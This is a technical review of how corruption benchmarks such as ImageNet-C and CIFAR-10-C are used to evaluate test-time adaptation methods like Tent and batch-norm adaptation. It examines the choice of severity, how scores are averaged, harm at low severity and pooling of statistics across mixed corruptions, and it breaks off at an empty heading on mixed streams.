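# How corruption benchmarks flatter test-time adaptation: ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C protocols examined

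## What the benchmarks contain and how adaptation is tested on them

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained model, here an image classifier, while it is in use. They adjust some of the model's parameters using the unlabeled images it receives. The aim is to recover accuracy that the classifier loses when its input no longer resembles its training set, for instance because of fog, a dirty lens or heavy compression. Researchers measure the gain against the source model, which is the classifier before any adjustment.

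The best-known gains from test-time adaptation come from ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, benchmarks in which algorithms damage ordinary photographs in controlled ways. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists a mean error on CIFAR-10-C of 43.5% for an unadapted network and 13.9% for the best method on the same network. Differences of that size depend on the method, but also on how strong the damage is, in what order the images arrive, which network researchers start from and how they choose the method's settings.

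### The images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five severities, from 1 (mildest) to 5 (strongest), so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in all. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are made the same way from the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

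The 15 types fall into four categories:

| Category | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|--|--|--|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted pane, a moving camera, a camera rushing toward the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, changing daylight |
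| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Flat lighting, local stretching, upsampling from low resolution, lossy compression |

Each corruption is a short program with a strength setting. For Gaussian noise, the program scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds to each a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and clips the results to that range. The Python library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the original code, which sets $\sigma$ for severities 1 to 5 to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at ImageNet size, and to 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 at CIFAR size. The contrast corruption shrinks each pixel's distance from the image mean to 5% of its original value at severity 5 on ImageNet and to 15% on CIFAR. A severity number therefore only labels a setting, and the same number can mean different strengths in the two benchmarks. The strongest Gaussian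 noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker per pixel than severity 2 in ImageNet-C, presumably because a tiny picture needs less noise to become unreadable.

Some corruptions vary randomly even at a fixed severity, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated these variations once and published the resulting images as files. In the project's README (Ecosyste.ms, *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*), they strongly prefer these files to corruptions computed on the fly because the files make evaluation deterministic. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image has slight JPEG damage in addition to its intended corruption.

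The CIFAR files have a different format, which *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes as arrays that share a single label file. The first 10,000 entries in each array are the test images at severity 1, and the last 10,000 are the same images at severity 5. The easiest test set to assemble is one corruption at one severity, because it is a single slice of one array.

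The benchmark also includes four corruption types for validation, one for each category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (more or less color). Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied these holdout corruptions because researchers who fit a model to the 15 test types would overestimate its robustness.

### The original purpose and the original score

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how well an existing network copes with damage that it did not meet in training. They defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions,

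$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with label $y$ from the ordinary data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $c(x)$ the damaged image. Their protocol permits ordinary data augmentation and extra training sets, discourages training on the benchmark's own corruptions, and asks researchers who do so anyway to state it clearly.

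To turn 75 error rates into one number they used the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The score for one corruption type adds up the errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The mCE is the average over the types:

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{CE}_c .$$

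AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and a worse network can exceed 100%. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Averaged over severities, that error ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with a 23.9% error on clean images, has a corruption error of 80% on Gaussian noise and 57% on brightness. Multiplying these by AlexNet's errors gives actual error rates of about 71% and 32%.

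An mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but it misclassifies 60.8% of the images on a plain average over all conditions, according to the accuracies in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020). Most adaptation papers omit the division by AlexNet's error and give plain error or accuracy, so a reader has to check which metric a table uses before comparing it with another.

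In the original use of ImageNet-C, the classifier handles each image separately, so shuffling or regrouping the images doesn't change the score. With adaptation, the model's answer for one image can depend on the others, so the score depends on how the test images are arranged as well as on the classifier. Schneider and colleagues proposed a second way of scoring, in which the model may use many unlabeled images with the same corruption, such as those from a camera in a sandstorm. They defined an ad hoc setting with one image at a time, a partial setting with batches of 8, and a full setting in which the model uses all 50,000 images of a condition before classifying any of them.

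### Batch normalization and batch-norm adaptation

The simplest adaptation method works on a standard component of convolutional networks, the batch-normalization layer. Such a network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. For each feature map, the layer takes the incoming values $z$, subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learned in training:

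$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over all positions in the current batch of images. It also keeps a running average of both, which an ordinary classifier uses after training. These stored values fit clean images, but noise or fog shifts the typical values in the feature maps. Subtracting the stored $\mu$ and dividing by the stored $\sigma$ then no longer produces a mean of zero and a variance of one, so every later layer receives input on a scale it wasn't trained on.

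Batch-norm adaptation replaces the stored statistics with those of the test images. It needs no labels and no gradient step, and all learned weights stay as they are. Since a small batch gives a shaky estimate, Schneider and colleagues blend the source statistics (subscript $s$) with the test statistics (subscript $t$) of a batch of $n$ images:

$$w=\frac{n}{n+N},\qquad \bar\mu=\mu_s+w\,(\mu_t-\mu_s),\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\sigma_s^2+w\,(\sigma_t^2-\sigma_s^2).$$

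Here $w$ is the weight of the test images, and $N$ is a pseudo-sample size, meaning that the stored training statistics count as much as $N$ additional images in the batch. With $N=16$ and a batch of 8, the test images have a weight of one third. As $N$ grows, the model approaches the unadapted source model, and with $N=0$ it uses only the test batch's statistics.

On ResNet-50, Schneider and colleagues found that adapting to even a single image helps if the prior is strong enough, lowering the mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%. Without a prior, the method needed around 8 images to outperform the unadapted network, and the gains leveled off after 16 to 32 images at an mCE of 62.2%. They recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. Tests on corruption benchmarks usually use much larger batches and set $N=0$.

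The mean and variance of a batch reflect whatever its images have in common. If the images share only fog, the correction removes part of the fog's effect. Shared content, such as dogs in every image, also affects the mean and variance, and the formula cannot separate it from the corruption.

### One step of Tent

Tent, the method on which much later work builds, adds learning to batch-norm adaptation. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, start from the observation that a classifier's confident predictions on corrupted images are more often correct than its uncertain ones, and that stronger corruption goes together with more uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$,

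$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k .$$

With ten classes, entropy reaches its maximum of about 2.30 (using natural logarithms) when all classes are equally probable. It falls to about 0.54 when one class has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, and to zero when one class has a probability of 100%.

A batch of test images then passes through the following sequence. The network classifies the batch, with every normalization layer using the mean and variance of that batch. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction and takes the average $L$ over the batch. It works out how $L$ would change with each scale and shift in the normalization layers, and moves those parameters a small step downhill:

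$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta},$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. All other weights remain frozen. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and Wang and colleagues restrict the update to them for stability and speed. In their experiments, updating the whole network never improved on the source model.

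Entropy is computed without labels, so a confident mistake lowers it just as well as a confident correct answer. For a single image, minimizing entropy has a trivial solution, which is to assign all probability to the class that is already most probable. Wang and colleagues guard against this by optimizing shared parameters over a whole batch, since a change that suits one image must also suit the others.

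The timing of Tent's update affects its score. In *tent.py*, a copy of the method's implementation, the function returns the predictions it computed before updating the parameters. Each batch therefore benefits only from parameter updates made on earlier batches. On the first batch, Tent gives exactly the same predictions as batch-norm adaptation with $N=0$, because the scales and shifts still have their source values. Any advantage over that simpler method has to build up over later batches.

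The same file contains an "episodic" switch, which restores the source model before every batch. With the default of one gradient step per batch, turning it on reduces Tent to batch-norm adaptation, because the code discards each update before any prediction can use it. Other authors use "episodic" to mean that the model is reset before each new corruption but keeps its state between batches of the same corruption. Below, "episodic" has this second meaning, and "continual" describes a run that carries the state from one corruption to the next.

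### The usual test procedure

A standard evaluation of an adaptation method runs as follows.

1. Load a source model trained on clean images. For CIFAR-10-C this is usually a WideResNet-28-10 network from RobustBench, a public collection of models. For CIFAR-100-C it is a ResNeXt-29 and for ImageNet-C a ResNet-50.
2. Pick one corruption type at one severity, in most recent papers severity 5.
3. Shuffle the images of that condition and cut them into batches, typically of 64 to 200.
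4. Feed the batches to the model in order. Record the predictions for each batch as it passes, compare them with the labels for scoring only, and let the method update the model. No image comes back for a second attempt.
5. Restore the source model and repeat with the next corruption type.
6. Average the error over the 15 types.

In symbols, if $B_1,\dots,B_T$ are the batches of one condition with $M$ images in total, the error is

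$$E=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in B_t}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i(\theta_{t-1},B_t)\neq y_i\big].$$

The prediction $\hat y_i$ depends on earlier batches, through the parameters $\theta_{t-1}$, and on the other samples in its own batch $B_t$. A fixed classifier's predictions depend on neither, so the formula becomes an ordinary error rate.

Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 with a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet-C, and batches of 128 with a learning rate of 0.001 on CIFAR. They shuffled the images once and used the same order for every method. With all 50,000 images, a batch size of 64 gives 782 updates per condition. Some of their tests did not follow step 4. On ImageNet-C they reported results for online adaptation, as described above, and for an offline variant, which updates the model on the test images and then classifies them in a second pass. Their main CIFAR comparison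 is entirely offline because the rival methods were offline.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) describes the procedure in full. It tests each method on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, starting from a fresh copy of the source model for each condition. All methods use the same sequence of batches, with 200 images and one gradient step per batch. Each stream of 10,000 images therefore produces 50 updates, the last of which comes after all the predictions have been made. Weights & Biases' *Tent Example*, a published run of the Tent code, compares the source model, batch-norm adaptation and Tent, the three entries that most tables begin with. Its source model, the same type of WideResNet, has an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images.

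Because the files are fixed and the source model is public, different groups can reproduce the reference score. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 56.49% accuracy for the unadapted network at severity 5, which matches the 43.5% error in the survey by Maharana and colleagues. Researchers can add a new method to an existing table without rerunning the old ones, which largely explains why the procedure has lasted.

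The main variation is in step 5. In the continual version, the model goes through all 15 corruptions in a fixed order, with no reset and no signal that the corruption has changed. According to Maharana and colleagues, this version commonly uses 10,000 images per corruption on the CIFAR benchmarks and 5,000 on ImageNet-C. Every corruption is applied to the same test set, so a continual run on CIFAR-10-C processes each of the 10,000 photographs 15 times, with a different corruption each time.

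Current work follows this protocol even when it changes parts of it. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested its method with a single image per batch, with and without resets between corruptions, and with the images either shuffled or grouped by class. It still reports one accuracy for each of the 15 corruption types and an average.

Taken together, the usual procedure settles these choices:

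- Severity: level 5 alone, or in some papers all five levels.
- Score: the plain average over the 15 corruption types.
- Make-up of the stream: one corruption type at one severity, with no clean images in between.
- Length: 10,000 images per corruption on CIFAR, and 5,000 or 50,000 on ImageNet-C.
- Resets: after every corruption, or never in the continual version.
- Order of the corruptions in a continual run: fixed, with abrupt changes.
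- Labels: shuffled, with all classes equally frequent and no class that is new to the source model.
- Batch size: between 64 and 200.
- Source model: a convolutional network with batch normalization, trained on clean images.
- Tuning: one learning rate and one number of steps for all 15 types.
- Comparison: error against the source model and earlier methods, with no limit on computing time.

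## Choosing the severity and averaging the scores

Anyone testing on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-C has to choose which of the five severities to use and how to combine the results into one score. Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error covers all five severities. Most recent adaptation papers report severity 5 alone, where the unadapted model makes the most mistakes and adaptation has the most to correct.

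### How severity 5 became the usual choice

The practice began before Tent. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted a network to each test image by training it to predict how copies of the image had been rotated. They reported ImageNet-C results only at severity 5. For CIFAR-10-C, they put the severity 5 results in the main text and the results for the other four severities in an appendix.

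Both approaches were in use in 2020. Schneider and colleagues reported the mean corruption error, though they noted that it is only one way to average. In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues reported CIFAR results at severity 5 and ImageNet-C results averaged over all five severities. Running the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C took a lot of compute, so they compared only the fastest methods there. Later papers kept the slow methods and tested fewer severities instead.

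Papers still reported scores in different ways in 2021. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) averages its main ImageNet-C result over all severities, but its detailed table of corruption types covers only severity 5. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) used the mean corruption error to evaluate *MEMO*, a method that adapts to several altered copies of a single image. Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) reported only the highest severity for *SITA*, explaining that they were following previous work.

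A year later, *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, a variant of Tent that learns only from test images with confident and sufficiently varied predictions. Its main ImageNet-C table covers only severity 5, with severities 1 to 4 moved to the supplement because of the page limit. Its CIFAR-10-C results, however, are averaged over all 75 conditions. Wang and colleagues had made the opposite choice on both benchmarks.

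By 2024, papers were adopting severity 5 by citing earlier work. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024) test on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and name Tent and MEMO among the earlier works they follow, although both had summarized their ImageNet-C results over all five severities. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (2025) uses severity 5 in all its experiments. Where these papers give a reason for the choice, it is precedent or lack of space.

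There are exceptions. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which is about attacks on adapting models, uses severity 3 by default. *CAFA* (2022) compares its method with others at several severities.

The choice of severity has a large effect on a method's score. In the tables by Niu and colleagues, Tent's error on ImageNet-C averages 57.4% at severity 5 and 42.9% over all five severities, with the same network and settings. The 44.0% in the original Tent paper is also an average over all five severities, so it is not comparable with a severity-5 result.

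### How the gain depends on severity

The most detailed results by severity for CIFAR-10-C come from Guha Majumdar and Saha, who tested batch-norm adaptation, Tent and their own version of EATA on all 75 conditions. Tent improves accuracy by 13.29 percentage points on average, and batch-norm adaptation achieves most of that gain without any learning. Tent's gain is 3.97 points at severity 1 and 24.93 at severity 5. A paper that tested Tent only at severity 5 would therefore report a gain 1.9 times the five-level average and more than six times the gain at severity 1.

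Part of the reason is headroom. At severity 1 the source model misclassifies only 13.1% of the images, so no method could gain more than 13.1 points. Dividing the gain by the source model's error gives the share of mistakes that adaptation removes:

$$\text{severity 1: } \frac{3.97}{13.10}\approx 30\%,\qquad \text{severity 5: } \frac{24.93}{43.51}\approx 57\%.$$

The table below repeats this calculation for every severity and adds averages calculated from Niu and colleagues' ImageNet-C tables for a ResNet-50.

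| Severity | CIFAR-10-C source error | Tent's gain | Share removed | ImageNet-C source error | Tent's gain | Share removed |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 13.1% | 4.0 | 30% | 39.4% | 8.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 7.8 | 42% | 50.2% | 13.4 | 27% |
| 3 | 25.1% | 12.6 | 50% | 60.3% | 19.3 | 32% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 17.2 | 53% | 72.3% | 24.4 | 34% |
| 5 | 43.5% | 24.9 | 57% | 82.0% | 24.6 | 30% |

On CIFAR-10-C, headroom explains only part of the sixfold difference in gain between severity 1 and severity 5. Headroom grows by a factor of 3.3 and the share removed grows by a factor of 1.9, which multiply to about six.

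Some of the rise in the share has a simple cause. The source model also makes mistakes on clean images, about 5.2% of the time for this type of network, and a method that corrects for corruption has no particular reason to fix those. They make up 40% of all mistakes at severity 1 but only 12% at severity 5. Subtracting them leaves the error that the corruption adds, and of this Tent removes 50% at severity 1, 58% at severity 2 and between 63% and 65% at the higher severities. The remaining differences are much smaller. A straight line describes all five averages to within half a point:

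$$\text{gain}\approx 0.69\times(\text{source error}-5.2)-1.5 .$$

On this reading, Tent removes about two thirds of the error that corruption adds, but it also adds a fixed error of about 1.5 points. This added error hardly matters at severity 5, but at severity 1 it cancels more than a quarter of the reduction. Five averages are too few to establish this rule, though the line correctly implies that adaptation does harm when a corruption adds very little error.

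On ImageNet-C, however, measured from a clean error of about 24%, Tent removes about half of the error that corruption adds at severities 1 to 4 and only 42% at severity 5. On some corruptions, Tent's gain in points also shrinks even though there is more error to remove. Between severities 4 and 5 of the contrast corruption, the source error rises from 79.5% to 94.6%, while Tent's gain falls from 36.2 to 19.7 points. Tent learns from the network's own predictions, and at severity 5 few of these are correct.

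Gains can also differ widely between conditions with nearly the same headroom. At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, the source error is 82.1% for defocus blur and 83.1% for elastic distortion, yet Tent gains 10.3 points on the first and 37.9 on the second. The gain therefore depends on the type of corruption as well as the source error. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* includes a check in which a ResNet-50 adapts using the true labels. Even then, its error is 44% on defocus blur, against 29% on elastic distortion. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, adapting with labels reduces the error at severity 5 from 82% to 35%. Headroom is an upper limit on the gain, and a method that adapts only a small part of the network can't be expected to reach it.

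### Equal severity, unequal difficulty

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the five strengths separately for each corruption type, so corruptions at the same severity can differ in difficulty. At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, Alfarra and colleagues measured source errors from 41.1% on brightness to 98.1% on impulse noise. *CAFA* reports a wider relative range on CIFAR-10-C at severity 4, from 5.9% on brightness to 52.3% on glass blur.

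Brightness at severity 5 is about as difficult for a ResNet-50 as Gaussian noise at severity 1. In the tables by Niu and colleagues, the source errors are 41.1% and 40.6%, and Tent gains 8.5 and 8.4 points. For these two conditions, the source error predicts the gain far better than the severity does.

Within a single corruption type, the numbers don't always follow the order of difficulty either. Su, Xu and Jia (2022), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, list results for snow on CIFAR-10-C:

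| Snow severity | Source error | Tent's error | Tent's gain |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 18.3% | 11.4% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 13.4% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 19.3% | 15.2% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 13.9% | 8.0 |

Severity 2 is harder than severity 3 for the source model, and severity 4 is harder than severity 5 for Tent. This is probably not specific to one network, because the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C also makes more mistakes at severity 2 than at severity 3 on both snow (68.1% and 64.8%) and elastic distortion (55.2% and 44.4%). One likely cause is that these corruptions have several settings, such as the size and density of snowflakes, and not all of them need become more harmful when severity increases.

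Difficulty also depends on the source model. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) groups corruptions by the source model's accuracy, and classes impulse noise as hard on CIFAR-10-C but easy on CIFAR-100-C.

### What the average hides

A plain average gives each of the 15 corruption types the same weight, but the gains are concentrated in a few of them. Guha Majumdar and Saha break Tent's gain down by category, averaged over the five severities:

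| Category | Types | Batch-norm adaptation's gain | Tent's gain | Share of Tent's total gain |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Noise | 3 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 42% |
| Blur | 4 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 31% |
| Digital | 4 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 17% |
| Weather | 4 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 10% |

The last column comes from multiplying each category's gain by its number of corruption types. Noise makes up a fifth of the benchmark but accounts for 42% of the gain. Without the three noise types, Tent's average gain would fall from 13.3 to 9.6 points. For someone building an outdoor camera, the 5.1-point gain on weather may be a better guide than either average.

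Averaging over all five severities still emphasizes strong corruption. Severities 4 and 5 account for 63% of Tent's total gain on CIFAR-10-C because the gains there are larger. The five-level average would represent real use only if all five severities were equally common in practice, and the benchmark wasn't based on a survey of how often each one occurs in camera images.

Guha Majumdar and Saha give a 95% interval of 10.28 to 16.29 points for Tent's average gain, which they obtained by resampling the 75 conditions as if they were independent. But the five severities of a corruption such as fog are versions of the same distortion. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), which measures how closely an unadapted network's error follows the drift in its hidden layers, accounts for this by resampling whole corruption types. Doing the same for Tent would leave 15 independent units instead of 75,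 and the interval would probably be wider. Tent's average benefit would not be in doubt, because it improves on the source model in 69 of the 75 conditions.

The same interval is a poor guide to whether Tent is better than batch-norm adaptation. The two methods' intervals overlap substantially, and Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that the order of the methods is uncertain. But most of the spread comes from differences between conditions, which affect both methods alike. A better test would compare the methods within each condition. Tent's lead in the average over corruption types is 0.5 points at severity 1 and grows with each severity level, reaching 1.9 points at severity 5.

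### Harm at low severity

Tent makes the classifier worse in the remaining six conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Batch-norm adaptation makes it worse in the same six and on fog at severity 2. In all of these conditions, the source model is already at least about 90% accurate.

A table for severity 5 would show no harm in this experiment, but at severity 1, Tent and batch-norm adaptation both do harm on 4 of the 15 corruption types. The damage is small. In the example Guha Majumdar and Saha give, brightness at severity 1, Tent loses 1.14 points and batch-norm adaptation loses 0.79.

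The likely cause is the fixed error, mentioned above, that comes from re-estimating the means and variances on test images. Under heavy noise the values stored in training are badly wrong, so even a rough estimate from 200 test images is an improvement. On slightly brightened images the stored values are almost right, and the new estimates mainly add sampling error. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that Tent's gradient step adds to the harm because it sharpens predictions that needed no correction.

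Whether a loss of this size matters depends on how common corruption is. Suppose that a system meets severe corruption in a fraction $q$ of its batches and nearly clean images in the rest, with a gain of 24.93 points in the first case and a loss of 1.14 in the second. Adaptation then breaks even when

$$24.93\,q=1.14\,(1-q),\qquad q\approx 4.4\%.$$

Even if only one batch in 20 were severely corrupted, Tent would slightly improve average accuracy. The harm would outweigh the benefit in a system that almost always receives good images, or in one where new mistakes on easy images are especially serious.

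The exact list of harmful conditions shouldn't be taken as general, since it comes from one source model on one benchmark. Other results differ in both directions:

- On ImageNet-C, the tables by Niu and colleagues contain no condition in which Tent does worse than the source model. The narrowest margin is 0.4 points, for brightness at severity 1.
- Su and colleagues found harm on CIFAR-10-C even at severity 5. With their ResNet-50, the error on brightness rises from 7.0% to 8.2% for both batch-norm adaptation and Tent.
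- Alfarra and colleagues found harm at severity 5 on ImageNet-C in a much harder condition. Using only the statistics of the test batch raises the error on defocus blur from 82.1% to 85.0%.
- *Uniformity First* (2025) tested a method for CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, on clean images and at all five severities. Accuracy improved at every level, and most at the high severities.

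Harm therefore often occurs at low severity, but it can also occur at higher severity, and low severity does not always lead to it. In all the CIFAR cases, the source model was already doing well.

Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA differs from batch-norm adaptation by only 0.09 points on average. They take this as a sign that filtering out unreliable images can leave the method almost inactive. A more likely cause is another filter, which skips an image if its prediction is too similar to the average of earlier predictions. Guha Majumdar and Saha set the limit on cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, to 0.05. Niu and colleagues used 0.05 for ImageNet but 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

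The difference matters because of the number of classes. If $K$ classes are equally frequent, the average prediction is close to $1/K$ for every class, and its cosine similarity with any single prediction $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}\,\lVert p\rVert}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} .$$

For 1,000 classes the minimum is about 0.03, so confident predictions can pass a limit of 0.05. For 10 classes it is about 0.32, so almost every image fails. This version also uses the ImageNet weight of 2,000 for the term that holds the parameters near their original values, whereas Niu and colleagues used 1 for CIFAR-10. Its harm rate of 7 in 75 is therefore weak evidence about EATA itself, which had a lower average error than Tent in the original CIFAR-10-C experiments.

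### The case for severity 5 and a fuller way to report

Severity 5 is worth including when the aim is to find out which of two methods corrects more damage, because it separates methods more clearly than the mild levels do. In the ImageNet-C results of Niu and colleagues, EATA's average error is 5.2 points lower than Tent's at severity 5 and only 0.6 points lower at severity 1.

However, the ranking of methods can change with severity. Niu and colleagues also tested ETA, which is EATA without the term that limits changes to the parameters. At severity 5 it beats Tent on all 15 corruption types, but at severity 1 it is slightly worse on five of them, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues describe a larger reversal for adversarial logit pairing, a method that changes training. It was surprisingly robust to some of the most severe corruptions, especially noise, but it hurt performance significantly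 at severities 1 to 3 and doubled the error on clean images. A comparison restricted to severe noise would have missed this harm.

The other argument for testing at only one severity is computing time. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) notes that ImageNet-C has 750,000 test images at each severity, so using all five takes five times as long. Niu and colleagues needed 113 seconds to run Tent on one condition of 50,000 images. At that speed, severity 5 takes about 28 minutes and all 75 conditions take about 2 hours and 20 minutes. They estimated that the method of Sun and colleagues, with its original settings, would take 12 hours per condition, which comes to 180 hours for severity 5 and 900 for the full benchmark. Computing time can justify a reduced test for slow methods, but hardly for Tent and similar ones.

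Three additional figures would keep the advantages of severity 5 and show what it leaves out. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the source model's error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, as before, and $E^{\text{ad}}_{s,c}$ for the error with adaptation. The gain in one condition, the share of error removed at one severity, and the rate of harm over the whole benchmark are then

$$G_{s,c}=E_{s,c}-E^{\text{ad}}_{s,c},\qquad R_s=\frac{\sum_c G_{s,c}}{\sum_c E_{s,c}},\qquad H=\frac{\text{number of conditions with } G_{s,c}<0}{75}.$$

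Reporting the average gain at each severity shows how much of a method's advantage depends on strong corruption. The share $R_s$ makes results with different source errors easier to compare. It is better to sum the gains and errors before dividing, as here, because the ratio for a single easy condition can vary widely when the source model makes few mistakes.

The rate of harm counts a loss of 0.01 points the same as a loss of 10, so a report should give the worst loss alongside it. Very small losses may also be due to chance. If only one of the source and adapted models is correct on 300 of 10,000 images, random variation alone shifts the accuracy gap by about $\sqrt{300}\approx 17$ images, or 0.17 points.

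Readers can still do part of this check when a paper reports only severity 5. They can take the headroom for each corruption type from the source model's row and calculate the share that the method removes. Brightness is the mildest corruption in such a table, and a method that barely improves on the source model there may well do harm at lower severities.

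## One corruption at a time in each test stream

Nearly all researchers test one corruption type at a time at a fixed severity, so every image in a batch has the same kind of damage at the same strength. This suits batch-norm adaptation, and methods such as Tent that build on it, because they estimate one mean and one variance per channel and apply them to the whole batch.

### What mixing does to the normalization statistics

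In a simple example, a channel's values have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images. Corruption A moves the mean to +2, corruption B moves it to −2, and both leave the variance at 1. In a batch that contains only A, subtracting the mean of 2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1 restores the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that the later layers were trained on. Normalizing a batch that contains only B by its own mean and standard deviation has the same effect.

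Now suppose that half the images have A and the other half have B. In general, if a share $p_k$ of the batch has corruption $k$, with mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$, the pooled statistics are

$$\mu=\sum_k p_k m_k,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_k p_k v_k+\sum_k p_k\,(m_k-\mu)^2 .$$

The last term is zero in a pure batch. Here it is 4 and the pooled mean is 0, so the pooled variance is $1+4=5$. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ shrinks each corruption's offset from 2 to about 0.89, leaving A's images centered at +0.89 and B's at −0.89. It also shrinks the spread within each corruption from 1 to about 0.45, so A and B are as far apart as before relative to that spread. The layer applies the same subtraction and division to every image, so it cannot correct two opposite shifts at once.

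Three variations on the example help to explain the test results below:

- **Uneven shares.** If 90% of the images have A and 10% have B, A's images end up at +0.26 but B's at −2.30, which is worse for B than no adaptation.
- **Clean images.** If half the images are clean and half have A, the clean ones move from 0 to −0.71. Adaptation has damaged images that needed no correction.
- **Shifts in the same direction.** If A moves the mean to +3 and B to +1, the pooled mean is 2 and the pooled variance is 2, so the two groups end up at +0.71 and −0.71. Adaptation removes the part of the shift that the corruptions share, so it can still help.

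### The case for long runs of one corruption

Schneider and colleagues gave the strongest argument for testing one corruption at a time. Scoring each image separately tests the model as if it had never seen the corruption before, but in many uses it has already processed thousands of images with the same one. X-ray or histology images from one acquisition system all differ from the training images in the same way. Dirt building up on a factory inspection camera, or a change in lighting, gives every later picture the same flaw. A car in a sandstorm records one sandy image after another. A test that doesn't let the model use this repetition understates how robust it could be.

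The argument holds when all the images come from one device and the corruption changes slowly compared with the time needed to fill a batch. It is weaker for a server that receives images from many devices, since one batch may contain fog from one camera and noise from another. An operator who knows which camera took each picture could restore the single-corruption case by keeping separate statistics for each camera. Otherwise, the model must use statistics pooled across cameras. Even a single camera can alternate quickly between conditions, as when a car passes through a series of tunnels. A sandstorm does produce a long run of one corruption, but consecutive frames also show similar objects, unlike the benchmark's shuffled images.

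Schneider and colleagues limited their claim to "many (but not all)" scenarios, and one of their controls shows why. Batch-norm adaptation reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C from 60.8% to 49.3% when they kept each corruption type and severity separate. When they shuffled the types and severities together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, so mixing removed almost all of the 11.5-point gain.

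The control also reversed the ranking of two networks. Group normalization computes its statistics within each image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. When each corruption was tested separately, a ResNet-50 with group normalization had a mean corruption error of 72.4%, compared with 62.2% for the adapted batch-norm network. On the shuffled images, the group-norm network did better, with a plain error of 57.3% against 60.9%.

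### Tests with mixed streams

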